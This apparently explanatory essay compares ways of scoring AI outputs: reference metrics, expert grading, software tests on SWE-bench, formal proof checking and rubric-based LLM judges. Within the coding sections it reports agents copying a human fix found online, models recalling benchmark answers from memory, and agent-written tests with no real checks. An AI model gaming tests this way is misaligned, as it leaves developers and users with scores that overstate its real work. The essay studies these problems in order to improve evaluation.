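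The 2026 comparison may be a little unfair to metrics that need references, because a metric that rewards similarity to a mediocre translation will penalize a better one. WMT (2026) used edited machine translations, or references that models had generated and selected, instead of having translators write references from scratch. Kanojia and colleagues built model-generated references, which human annotators later scored. Some were as good as the best competing systems, but others scored up to 17 points out of 100 lower.

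Kanojia and colleagues also found a reason to keep references. They first selected translations by combining the rankings of two learned metrics, but 145 of the 3,277 selected documents were in the wrong language. Of 198 translations meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. The metrics had ranked fluent Russian above correct Kazakh. With a Kazakh reference, even BLEU would have given the Russian translations low scores, because they would have shared hardly any words with the reference.

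### Executive decisions

The source text determines most of what a good translation should say. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks where much less is determined in advance. Forty-seven professionals in finance, marketing, business and product management wrote 413 questions based on cases they had worked on. Each question describes a situation in a European company in about 200 words and asks for a plan. A German personnel decision, for instance, might require a step involving the works council, which represents employees. Whoever wrote a question also wrote a checklist of five to ten things a good answer should include.

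Six leading models of the time answered the questions. Two experts independently graded every answer without knowing which model had written it. They gave marks from 1 to 5 for domain knowledge, fit with local rules and customs, reasoning, communication and practicality, checked the answers against the checklist, and ranked them by preference. The work took more than 4,000 hours. Arnal and colleagues counted a question as solved if the marks averaged at least 3 and the answer met at least 60% of the checklist.

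The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the questions, and the weakest, Mistral Large, solved 18.4%. The authors also wrote answers to 33 questions, and other experts graded these blind alongside the models' answers. The authors solved 92.4% of these questions, and graders preferred their answers to every model's answer 74% of the time.

The difference in solve rates probably exaggerates the experts' lead. Question writers had to revise each question or its checklist until a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the checklist on average, which selected for questions that are hard for models. The people who wrote the human answers had also written the checklists, so they knew what was on them. The preference rankings are better evidence because graders could prefer an answer that missed items on the checklist.

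Arnal and colleagues then calculated BLEU and ROUGE on 32 questions, using the expert's answer as the reference. They also had an LLM judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, grade all the answers in the same three ways as the experts. The marks are averages out of 5, and BLEU ranges from 0 to 100.

| Model | Experts' marks, 32 questions | ROUGE | BLEU | Experts' marks, all questions | LLM judge's marks, all questions |
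|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.15 | 0.43 | 3.7 | 4.14 | 4.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.78 | 0.41 | 3.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.68 | 0.43 | 4.1 | 3.78 | 3.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.57 | 0.41 | 3.5 | 3.64 | 3.45 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.30 | 0.41 | 3.5 | 3.41 | 3.22 |
| Mistral Large | 3.10 | 0.36 | 2.4 | 3.04 | 2.72 |

Neither BLEU nor ROUGE reproduced the experts' ranking. BLEU put Opus 4.8 first and gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 the same score, although the experts saw clear differences between them. Arnal and colleagues concluded that such metrics are not useful for assessing leading models on this kind of work. That conclusion is fair for anyone choosing between the top five, but the scores contain some information, since BLEU ordered 10 of the 15 pairs of models as the experts did, tied three and reversed two.

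On single answers, the correlation with the experts' average mark was 0.27 for BLEU and 0.37 for ROUGE. Two experts' marks for the same answer had a correlation of only 0.29 across the whole dataset. If the experts' errors are independent, the calculation used for the ICLR reviewers implies that even a perfect metric would have a correlation of only about 0.67 with the average of two experts. A third expert would reach about 0.36, so on single answers ROUGE did roughly as well as one more expert would.

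The comparison is rough, because the 0.29 comes from all 413 questions and the 0.37 from 32. Some of ROUGE's correlation may also come from giving low scores to Mistral Large's weak answers, as one broken system can inflate a correlation in translation. Still, the comparison helps explain why ROUGE can be tolerable at scoring single answers but bad at ranking whole models. Experts' disagreements largely average out over many questions. The ten harshest graders, as a group, produced nearly the same ranking as all the graders together, and so did the ten most lenient. ROUGE's errors do not average out, and after 32 questions it still scored Opus 4.8 level with Fable 5 and ahead of GPT-5.5.

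The LLM judge ranked all six models in the same order as the experts. Its preference rankings also agreed more closely with an individual expert's (a tau of 0.47) than two experts' rankings agreed with each other (0.34). Arnal and colleagues call this higher agreement an artifact, noting that the judge exaggerated the differences between models by overrating the best and underrating the worst. They warn against treating the judge as more representative than a human expert.

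The judge's marks were too spread out, falling by 1.82 points from the best model to the worst, compared with 1.10 for the experts' marks. But stretching the scale cannot raise Kendall's tau. The judge may have been more consistent than a single expert, like the formulas that Goldberg fitted to psychologists' judgments. It may also have responded to some general feature of a model's writing that tends to go with quality, in which case it would miss bad advice from a good model. Arnal and colleagues tested only one judge, and their results cannot rule this out.

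### Word matching and the single reference

Suppose we add a second reference, "a cat is lying on the rug", and count a sequence if it occurs in either reference. The paraphrase now scores 0.52, twice as much as before, and with enough references it would eventually match one exactly. The false sentence still scores 0.76. More references can therefore correct BLEU's low scores for good answers with unusual wording, but not its high score for a sentence in which one word has reversed the meaning. That error occurs because BLEU counts matching words without regard to how they affect the sentence's meaning.

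Extra references have helped less in practice than this example suggests. In *BLEU Might Be Guilty but References Are Not Innocent* (2020), Freitag, Grangier and Caswell found that using several references did not improve BLEU's correlation with human judgments on high-quality translations. The correlation did improve, for every modern metric they tried, including those based on embeddings, when linguists paraphrased the existing references, which tended to share the stiff phrasing typical of translations. Similarly, FID uses a large set of real images as its reference but still departs from human judgments, partly because the Inception network represents images poorly.

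In translation, metrics seem to fail mostly because of how they compare texts. A single reference contains nearly all the meaning that a good translation must convey, so even chrF ranks systems fairly well. LLM judges improve on chrF by checking the translation's meaning against the source.

For executive decisions, relying on a single reference answer is probably a bigger problem than matching exact wording. Fable 5's answers averaged 4.15 out of 5 from the experts and 3.7 out of 100 from BLEU, so a good answer may share very little wording with the expert's. A metric that recognized synonyms would be fairer to answers that recommend the same plan in other words, but even a metric that compared meaning perfectly would give a sound plan a lower score if it differed from the reference. EuroExec included no embedding metric and only one reference per question, so its results do not show how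 much each problem contributes to the low scores.

The hospital would have the same difficulty with its infection report. The analyst's reference might recommend retesting stored samples with the old laboratory method. Another good report might instead recommend comparing the ward with others that switched tests in the same week. These recommendations differ in meaning, so a better measure of similarity would still rate them as different.

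A checklist avoids this problem because it specifies what a good answer must include and leaves the rest open. Both reports would earn credit for an item such as "checks whether the change of test explains the rise". The EuroExec experts also agreed more closely when they used the checklists. The correlation between two experts was 0.52 with the checklists, compared with 0.29 for their general marks.

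## Scoring by running tests

Software tests work like a checklist that a computer can go through without a human grader. Programmers were writing tests long before AI models wrote code, so the designers of coding benchmarks could reuse existing tests.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. In such a project, a user who finds a bug reports it as an issue. A developer then submits a patch, meaning a set of changes to the code, and one of the project's maintainers decides whether to merge it. Each SWE-bench problem is an issue that a human developer has already fixed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the grading:

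1. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix.
2. It writes a patch without seeing the tests.
3. A program applies the patch and runs tests that failed on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. The research group Epoch AI lists these as Fail-to-Pass tests.
4. The program also runs Pass-to-Pass tests, which passed before and must still pass, in case the patch has broken something else.
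5. The model solves the problem only if every test passes.

One issue concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function in the mathematics library SymPy. Given a, n and p, it should find every x for which xⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. For a = 289, n = 5 and p = 17, the answer is 0 because 289 is divisible by 17, but the function did not return it. A Fail-to-Pass test can call the function with these numbers and check that 0 is among the answers. Pass-to-Pass tests can call it with numbers it already handled correctly.

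Tests like these try only some of the possible inputs. A patch can pass every test and still give wrong answers for numbers nobody tried, just as Wittgenstein's pupil passed every test up to 1000 and then went wrong.

### Why developers use tests as rewards

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes in its *Research Update* (August 2025) that tests are reusable, run quickly and need no human review, which suits reinforcement learning. A test's result also depends on what the code does, so a model cannot improve it by describing its work confidently, as it might with a human rater or an LLM judge.

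Two patches that pass the same tests earn the same reward, even if one is clear and well documented and the next developer will have to rewrite the other. METR therefore suspected that models would become better at work that programs can grade than at other work. If so, test scores would overstate how useful the models are. Tests can also reward shortcuts. In some of METR's runs, the agent (a model that can run commands and edit files) found the human developer's fix online. METR excluded those runs, but an algorithm that used only the test results would have rewarded the copying.

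### When people review code that passed

METR compared test results with code review on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Maintainers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each issue. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, passed the tests in 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points). METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its patches and judged that none was ready to merge as submitted.

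Four of the 15 patches had passed the tests. One of these still had a fault in its core function. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing errors, and two had other problems, such as being hard to read. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four mergeable, about a third of the time a maintainer had taken to do the whole job. The sample was very small, the repair times were rough guesses, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects. METR thought the results might help explain why experienced developers in an earlier trial had worked more slowly with AI.

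In March 2026 METR published a larger study with project maintainers. It used SWE-bench Verified, 500 problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 after engineers screened the original benchmark for bad tests and vague descriptions. Four maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 issues. The patches came from five models, ranging from one from mid-2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from late 2025. METR did not tell the maintainers which patches came from people. It asked them to ignore missing tests, which favored the AI patches.

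Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 patches that human developers had written for these issues and that the projects had merged at the time. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI patches' acceptance rate by 0.68. The test score stayed the same, because every human patch passes the tests. METR reported an average gap of 34.9 points before this adjustment and 24.2 points after it, which together imply that the models passed the tests on about 57.6% of issues and had patches accepted on about 22.7%:

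Gap before adjustment = 57.6 − 22.7 = 34.9

Gap after adjustment = 57.6 / 1.00 − 22.7 / 0.68 = 57.6 − 33.4 = 24.2

METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass. These averages suggest a little over 40%.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. It also depends on a baseline from only 47 patches, and METR left the baseline's margin of error, about 13 points, out of its calculations. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points if the true baseline were 55% and about 30 points if it were 81%. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the human patches, since their projects contain them. That would have raised the baseline and made the adjusted gap too large.

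The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so we can't tell whether the project's standards are high or the reviewer was unusually strict. METR also estimated how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when scored by the tests and 8 minutes when scored by the maintainers. METR found weak evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but the evidence disappeared when it counted only the models that were the best at their release.

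### What the maintainers objected to

For most rejections, the maintainers gave one of three main reasons: the patch did not fix the issue or had bugs, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches had faults in their core function. For many issues where earlier patches had failed the tests, Claude Opus 4 wrote patches that passed but had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, while GPT-5's code quality was much worse than that of the Anthropic models.

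The Decoder, a news site, emphasized that many of the rejections came from basic functional errors, not just style. Such errors are a reason to write better tests. Once a maintainer has pointed out an input on which a patch fails, anyone can add it to the tests, so these rejections provide no evidence about tacit knowledge.

Some quality problems are violations of the project's written rules, such as those on formatting or documentation. Programs called linters check many formatting rules, and projects often run them on every patch, but SWE-bench does not score whether a patch follows the written rules. METR's maintainers did not have linters because they were reviewing changes to old versions of the code.

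Other objections are matters of taste, such as whether code is too verbose or will be hard to change later. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from a C++ project that required the model to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the others directly to the standard error stream. The user sees the same message either way. But if a developer later changes the function to write warnings to a file, the first line will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen.

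Tests of the program's current output would not catch this. A maintainer did catch it, and could explain the objection clearly enough to make it a grading criterion. Some of what looks like taste can therefore be codified after a skilled person has seen an example. But this criterion covers only one function in one project, and somebody had to notice the problem before writing it. Similarly, Feigenbaum's experts remembered an exception only when he proposed a rule.

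METR put violations of standards and matters of taste in the same category, so its results do not show how many rejections were about taste. Maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable but rejected 32%, so many of those rejections probably concerned finishing touches. Finishing touches cannot explain the whole gap between the AI patches' test results and the maintainers' decisions, however. When METR counted every patch that was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable as a success, the models' scores were still only about half of their test scores.

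METR did not conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after review. METR thought better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The models it tested are also old now.

### Newer models and real projects

FrontierCode, the benchmark with the `LOG_WARNING()` task, tests newer models against maintainers' standards. It comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects spent more than 40 hours on each task, writing tests and criteria for a patch they would merge. Programs run the tests and check that the patch stays within scope, and an LLM judge grades qualities such as readability. A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

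Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria than the previous version. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, compared with 54.6% and 53.3% on the previous version. So on difficult work, even recent models often fall short of what maintainers ask for. Cognition chose hard tasks and gives partial credit on the less important criteria, so these scores are not merge rates and can't be used to judge whether METR's gap has narrowed.

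Running code can reveal faults that expert reviewers miss. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined patches meant to make software run faster. Maintainers of real projects merged 41% of the patches from agents and 80% of those from people. The researchers then measured 30 of the merged patches. Nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower on its main workload. In 14, newly generated tests revealed a change in the program's behavior that the patch description had not mentioned.

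*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent patches and found that their odds of being fixed later were 1.62 times those of human patches in the same projects. Agents and people may have worked on different kinds of problems, which could explain part of the difference.

Agents now write many of the tests too. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, 2026) analyzed 86,156 changes that five coding agents made to test files and found that 80.2% contained weak explicit checks or none. A test without a check runs the code but doesn't compare the result with anything, so it passes as long as the program doesn't crash. FrontierCode guards against this by requiring the model's tests to fail on the original code.

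### Good code that fails the tests

Tests can also be too strict. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. In 59.4% of the problems, they found flaws in the tests or description serious enough to make the problem extremely difficult or impossible even for a perfect programmer.

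In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one issue asked a diagram tool to display the types that programmers had declared in their code. The human developer had written a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests imported it by name. A model that solved the problem with a differently named function failed because the tests could not find `get_annotation`.

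In another 18.8%, the tests covered behavior that the description did not mention. The `nthroot_mod` problem was one of these. The human patch had fixed three issues together, so its tests covered all three, but the benchmark described only the missing zero. Models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI chose problems that were hard for its model, so the flaw rate for the whole benchmark is lower. Even if all the other problems were sound, 82 of the 500 (16%) would be flawed. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 5% to 10%. These flaws also affect METR's study, which treated every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. METR had checked 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where a good patch had failed. The sample was small and not random. If more good patches failed the tests than METR assumed, the real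 gap would be smaller.

Overly strict tests can also reward a model for having seen the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some problems or their fixes from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software. A good programmer who had not seen that release would probably have failed.

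OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which reports the audit, estimated that about 30% of the 731 public problems were broken. Some had overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading descriptions. Others had tests that checked too little, so incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers named weak tests of this kind as the main flaw in 9.4% of all the problems, while a review by AI agents, with a human making the final decision, put the figure at 4.1%.

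The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the problems are broken, at least 10 of those 80 points came from broken problems, because the sound ones could contribute no more than 70.

OpenAI traced many of these flaws to how the tests were written. A developer who submits a patch writes tests to confirm that change, and may have settled the requirements in a long discussion with the maintainers. The tests serve that purpose well, but nobody designed them to accept every other good solution.

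### Formal proof

Mathematics allows a much stronger executable check than running tests, because a proof covers every case instead of a few sample inputs. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results.

A person still has to judge whether the formal statement says what it should. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

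For all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so this statement is false, with a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 as a counterexample. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though nobody could prove it. An expert would spot this mistake immediately, but other statements are far harder to check. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem about symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions.

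The formal statement may also cover less than the paper. OpenAI released Lean code for 290 of the mathematical results it published in October 2026. Buzzard notes that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and that OpenAI had not claimed it did.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, did not have this problem. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds:

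1. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Two of those checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound. Sutherland (2026) published one of the first sets of checks within hours of the release, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

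On 25 November a group at Anthropic posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines and the same theorem statements as the original. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it passed all his checks the next day, as the original had. Machine checks thus settled whether the proof was correct. People had supplied the formal statement, agreed on it before the proof existed, and decided to trust Lean's axioms and the checking software.

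Mathematicians also want a proof to show them why a theorem is true. After the announcement, Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Written out in ordinary mathematical prose, the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Rubinstein has been writing a guide with the help of AI models. The 22 November draft had 265 pages and still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove.

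The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that something counts as a proof only if people can share it, follow it and gain insight from it. On this definition, nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis yet. They are right that mathematicians want understanding, but calling the triumph "empty" goes too far, because number theorists had derived many results by assuming the hypothesis was true, and those results now hold whether or not anyone understands the proof.

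A proof checker cannot help choose between correct proofs, since it accepts them all. Length is easy to count but is a poor substitute for clarity. Anthropic's group also posted a version for people to read, which is 300,000 lines long, about four times the length of the compact one. McBurnett also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who wants his colleagues to put less weight on being first and more on finding a result's "right proof". They will have to read and discuss the candidates to decide which one that is.

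## Scoring by written criteria and a language-model judge

Mathematicians can describe much of what makes a proof clear, even though nobody can write a program that tests for it. They might ask that a proof state its main idea early and explain why each step is needed. Developers can put criteria like these in a rubric and have an LLM judge apply it, which lets them grade advice, plans and essays as well as code.

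### From criteria to a score

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, scores answers to questions about health. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted part of it for Japan and describe how the scoring works:

1. Physicians write the criteria for a conversation, such as advising the user to call an ambulance.
2. They give each criterion points, which are positive for desirable content and negative for errors and safety risks.
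3. An LLM judge reads the answer with one criterion at a time and marks the criterion as met or not met.
4. A program adds up the points for the criteria met and divides the sum by the total of all the positive points.

A model's overall score is its average across conversations, and a negative average counts as zero.

Suppose the hospital scores its infection reports this way. Report A, the one the manager liked, blames lapses in handwashing and recommends refresher training. Report B, which is a page and a half long, points out that the rise began the week the laboratory changed its test, says nobody yet knows whether infections really rose, and recommends retesting stored samples.

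| Criterion | Points | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the change since last quarter | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Includes monthly totals | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Names a lapse in care that could explain a rise | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Recommends a step that would reduce infections | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Mentions any change in laboratory testing | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Runs over one page | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | 16 possible | 12 | 7 |

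Report A scores 12/16 = 0.75 and report B scores 7/16 = 0.44. The infection-control doctor much prefers report B, because report A's explanation is probably wrong and would send nurses to training they may not need. The judge marked every line correctly, so a better judge would give the same scores.

Giving laboratory testing more weight would help report B, but B would overtake report A only if that criterion were worth more than nine points. No report could earn those points in a quarter when the test didn't change. The doctor also doesn't add up points; because of the new test, she gives the handwashing explanation no weight at all, which McDowell calls silencing.

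A rubric can include rules for such cases. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives no points to an answer that contains a safety-critical error. The hospital could likewise give no points for a cause unless the report has ruled out a change in testing. But somebody has to think of the rule, and the doctor might not have thought of laboratory tests before she saw this quarter's figures.

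Experts also make ordinary mistakes when they write criteria. More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected during quality control were defects in the original HealthBench rubrics. One rubric gave 7 points for stopping a medication and subtracted 10 for the same thing, because several physicians had written criteria for the case and nobody had reconciled them. Another subtracted 8 points for first-aid instructions that a good answer should include.

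Criteria can also depend on where their writers work. In one conversation, a user describes chest pain, and the original criteria, written for Brazil, require Brazilian emergency numbers. Hisada and colleagues translated the case into Japanese and collected 54 answers from 18 models. None met the emergency-call criterion, although most told the user to dial 119, the correct number in Japan. After physicians adapted the criteria, 48 of the 54 answers met it, and the score for the same answer by Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 0.51 to 0.84.

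These errors hardly affected the ranking of models. The 18 models ranked similarly under the translated and adapted rubrics (a tau of 0.82). But on identical answers, the judge's verdict changed for 17.7% of the criteria that had new wording. Some of those changes were noise, since verdicts also changed for 7.3% of the criteria whose wording stayed the same.

A criterion may also reward something the model was not asked to do. Zhao and colleagues asked ten models to interpret laboratory reports. Some criteria required the answer to state the relevant medical rule and name its source, usually a Chinese guideline, though the instructions did not mention sources. The models earned an average of 17% of the points for stating the rule and its source, but 37% for applying the rule to the patient. The researchers defend the requirement because a named source lets a doctor check the advice, but they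 acknowledge that the low score partly reflects how readily models cite sources without prompting.

*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the weights from fewer than 100 overall ratings by people, so experts don't have to choose them. A language model proposes criteria, a program adds relevant metrics from a library of 48, and a regression finds the weighted combination that best fits the ratings. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the combination had a tau of 0.38 with people's verdicts on product descriptions, compared with 0.27 for the same judge using the original instructions for human raters. On chatbot answers the two were nearly equal, at 0.34 and 0.33. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the method did worse than the judge alone on travel plans (−0.03 compared with 0.20), though with only 72 rated plans both figures are very uncertain. As Dawes warned, weights fitted to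 a small sample can reflect chance patterns.

### Criteria drift

People often don't know all their criteria until they start grading. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine developers use EvalGen. The tool suggests criteria, collects a person's thumbs-up or thumbs-down grades, and then picks automated checks that match those grades. The developers worked with a model that extracted the names of people, brands and other entities from tweets.

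Five of the nine developers wanted to add criteria when they saw kinds of bad output they had not expected, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two of them first rejected any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another developer noticed that some outputs kept the hashtag symbol and others dropped it, and had to work out which was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the developer said.

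Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they had to grade outputs to find out what their criteria were. One developer twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed fine, just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

The study observed only nine people in short sessions, which is not enough to show that criteria never settle. Shankar and colleagues suspect that the criteria would not have settled even with more time, because the developers were adapting their standards to this model's outputs, and a new model's outputs would be different. A developer who relaxes "all" to "most" may have realized that she never wanted the strict rule, or she may have become used to the model's mistakes.

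If experts finalize a rubric before they see any outputs, it has no criterion for failures they did not foresee, so an answer with such a failure can still get full marks. The problem gets worse as models change, because the experts wrote the rubric with older models' mistakes in mind. Revising the rubric makes old and new scores incomparable unless someone regrades the old outputs, and people who revise it after seeing which model is ahead may unintentionally favor that model.

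One of the developers suggested making everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. The hospital could follow this advice by having the doctor grade 20 past reports, write the rubric, regrade the same reports with it, and keep the rubric fixed while comparing models. This would not have helped with the laboratory's new test if none of the 20 reports came from a quarter with a similar change.

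### How often judges match experts

Researchers can check whether an LLM judge applies a rubric as experts would. OpenAI asked physicians to mark thousands of HealthBench answers against 34 widely used criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed these labels in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The labels cover 29,511 answer-criterion pairs, each usually marked by two physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs.

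The usual measure here is macro F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores for the labels "met" and "not met". Each F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it gives that label with the share of the label's true cases it finds. The physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, but a judge that marked everything as met would score only about 0.44. GPT-4.1, the original HealthBench judge, scored 0.709.

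For comparison, *MeditronFO* (2026) scored each physician against the others who had marked the same answer and got 0.672. A newer judge, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.698 on the same labels. The next table adds two medical benchmarks from November 2026 and *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of professional work. In GDPval, experts compare a model's work with a human professional's on the same task. The GDPval figures are simple percentages of agreement, and the others are F1.

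| Test | Judge with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, Gemma-4-31B (*MeditronFO*) | 0.698 | 0.672 |
| Japanese HealthBench, nine judge set-ups (Hisada and colleagues) | 0.795–0.851 | 0.756 |
| Chinese laboratory reports (Zhao and colleagues) | 0.930 | 0.904 |
| Professional tasks (*GDPval*) | 66% | 71% |

The Japanese row makes the language-model judges look better than they are relative to physicians. Hisada and colleagues compared the judges with final labels that physicians had settled after reviewing their disagreements, but compared individual physicians with each other before that review. Two physicians who each make mistakes will match each other less often than either matches the corrected labels.

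Zhao and colleagues made a fairer comparison by measuring the judge against the majority of three physicians, and each physician against the other two, with a fourth settling any disagreement. The judge did slightly better than the physicians, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and all the answers came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both the judge and the physicians agreed least on whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly to the patient, which is probably the most important question a doctor would ask.

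A current language-model judge given a specific medical criterion agrees with a physician about as well as another physician would. This is an achievement, but physicians often disagree with each other. In GDPval, OpenAI took tasks on which an expert had preferred the human's work to GPT-5's and showed both pieces of work to other experts, who preferred GPT-5's in 23% of their ratings.

Borgohain and Mariathas found little evidence that more precise wording would reduce disagreement among physicians. The criterion being applied explained only about 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Adding missing details to the cases would therefore probably help more than rewriting the criteria, though missing context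 and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation. These 34 criteria had also already gone through a process of physician agreement, and a first draft might gain much more from rewriting.

Judges that match physicians about equally well can still produce different scores. *MeditronFO* graded gpt-oss-120b on HealthBench with Gemma-4-31B and compared the results with OpenAI's scores. Gemma's scores were 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark, 11.6 points higher on the hard questions and 6.4 points lower on the 34 shared criteria. No single correction would make the two sets of scores comparable, so a developer who changes the judge has to regrade every model.

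Results vary far more outside medicine. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) built JUDGE-BENCH from 20 sets of human judgments about language and tested 11 models on it. GPT-4o did best on average. Its agreement with people, measured by kappa, was 0.84 on a test of instruction following but −0.24 on one set of conversations rated for safety. Its ratings of recipes correlated with the combined human rating at 0.78, compared with 0.65 for a typical individual's ratings. On one set of dialogues, the correlation was 0.26 for GPT-4o and 0.56 for a typical individual.

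Every model's ratings correlated better with non-experts' ratings than with experts'. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that language models also pick up, while experts apply stricter standards from their field. But the experts and non-experts had mostly rated different material, so the tasks may explain the difference. The figures for safety are low partly because some models refused to answer and the researchers replaced refusals with random ratings.

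All 11 models are now old, and the medical results suggest that judges have improved. The tasks also differ, since a HealthBench judge checks whether an answer advises calling an ambulance, whereas many JUDGE-BENCH tasks involve judging how engaging or coherent a text is. Splitting a judgment into narrow criteria makes each verdict easier to reproduce, but the total score may not match the expert's overall view, as with the two ward reports.

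### Length, position and a model's own output

A rubric can reward long answers even if the judge applies it correctly, since a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. Zhao and colleagues measured this by asking two models for concise, normal and detailed answers to the same questions. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the median length rose from about 500 characters to 1,900. Scores, which run from 0 to 1, rose by an average of 0.058 for every extra 1,000 characters.

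Part of that increase may be deserved, because a detailed answer can include a warning that a short one leaves out. When Zhao and colleagues corrected for length, the ranking of ten models on real laboratory reports did not change, but a different model came second on the simpler scenarios. A length penalty is a crude remedy, since in the ward example it took two points off report B for explaining the problem properly.

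A language-model judge comparing two answers may favor whichever comes first. Developers can check for this by asking again with the order reversed. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in only about 65% of comparisons. Newer judges are probably more consistent, but the check takes just one extra query per comparison, and counting only verdicts that stay the same when the order is reversed removes most of the bias. Scoring one answer at a time against a rubric avoids the problem.

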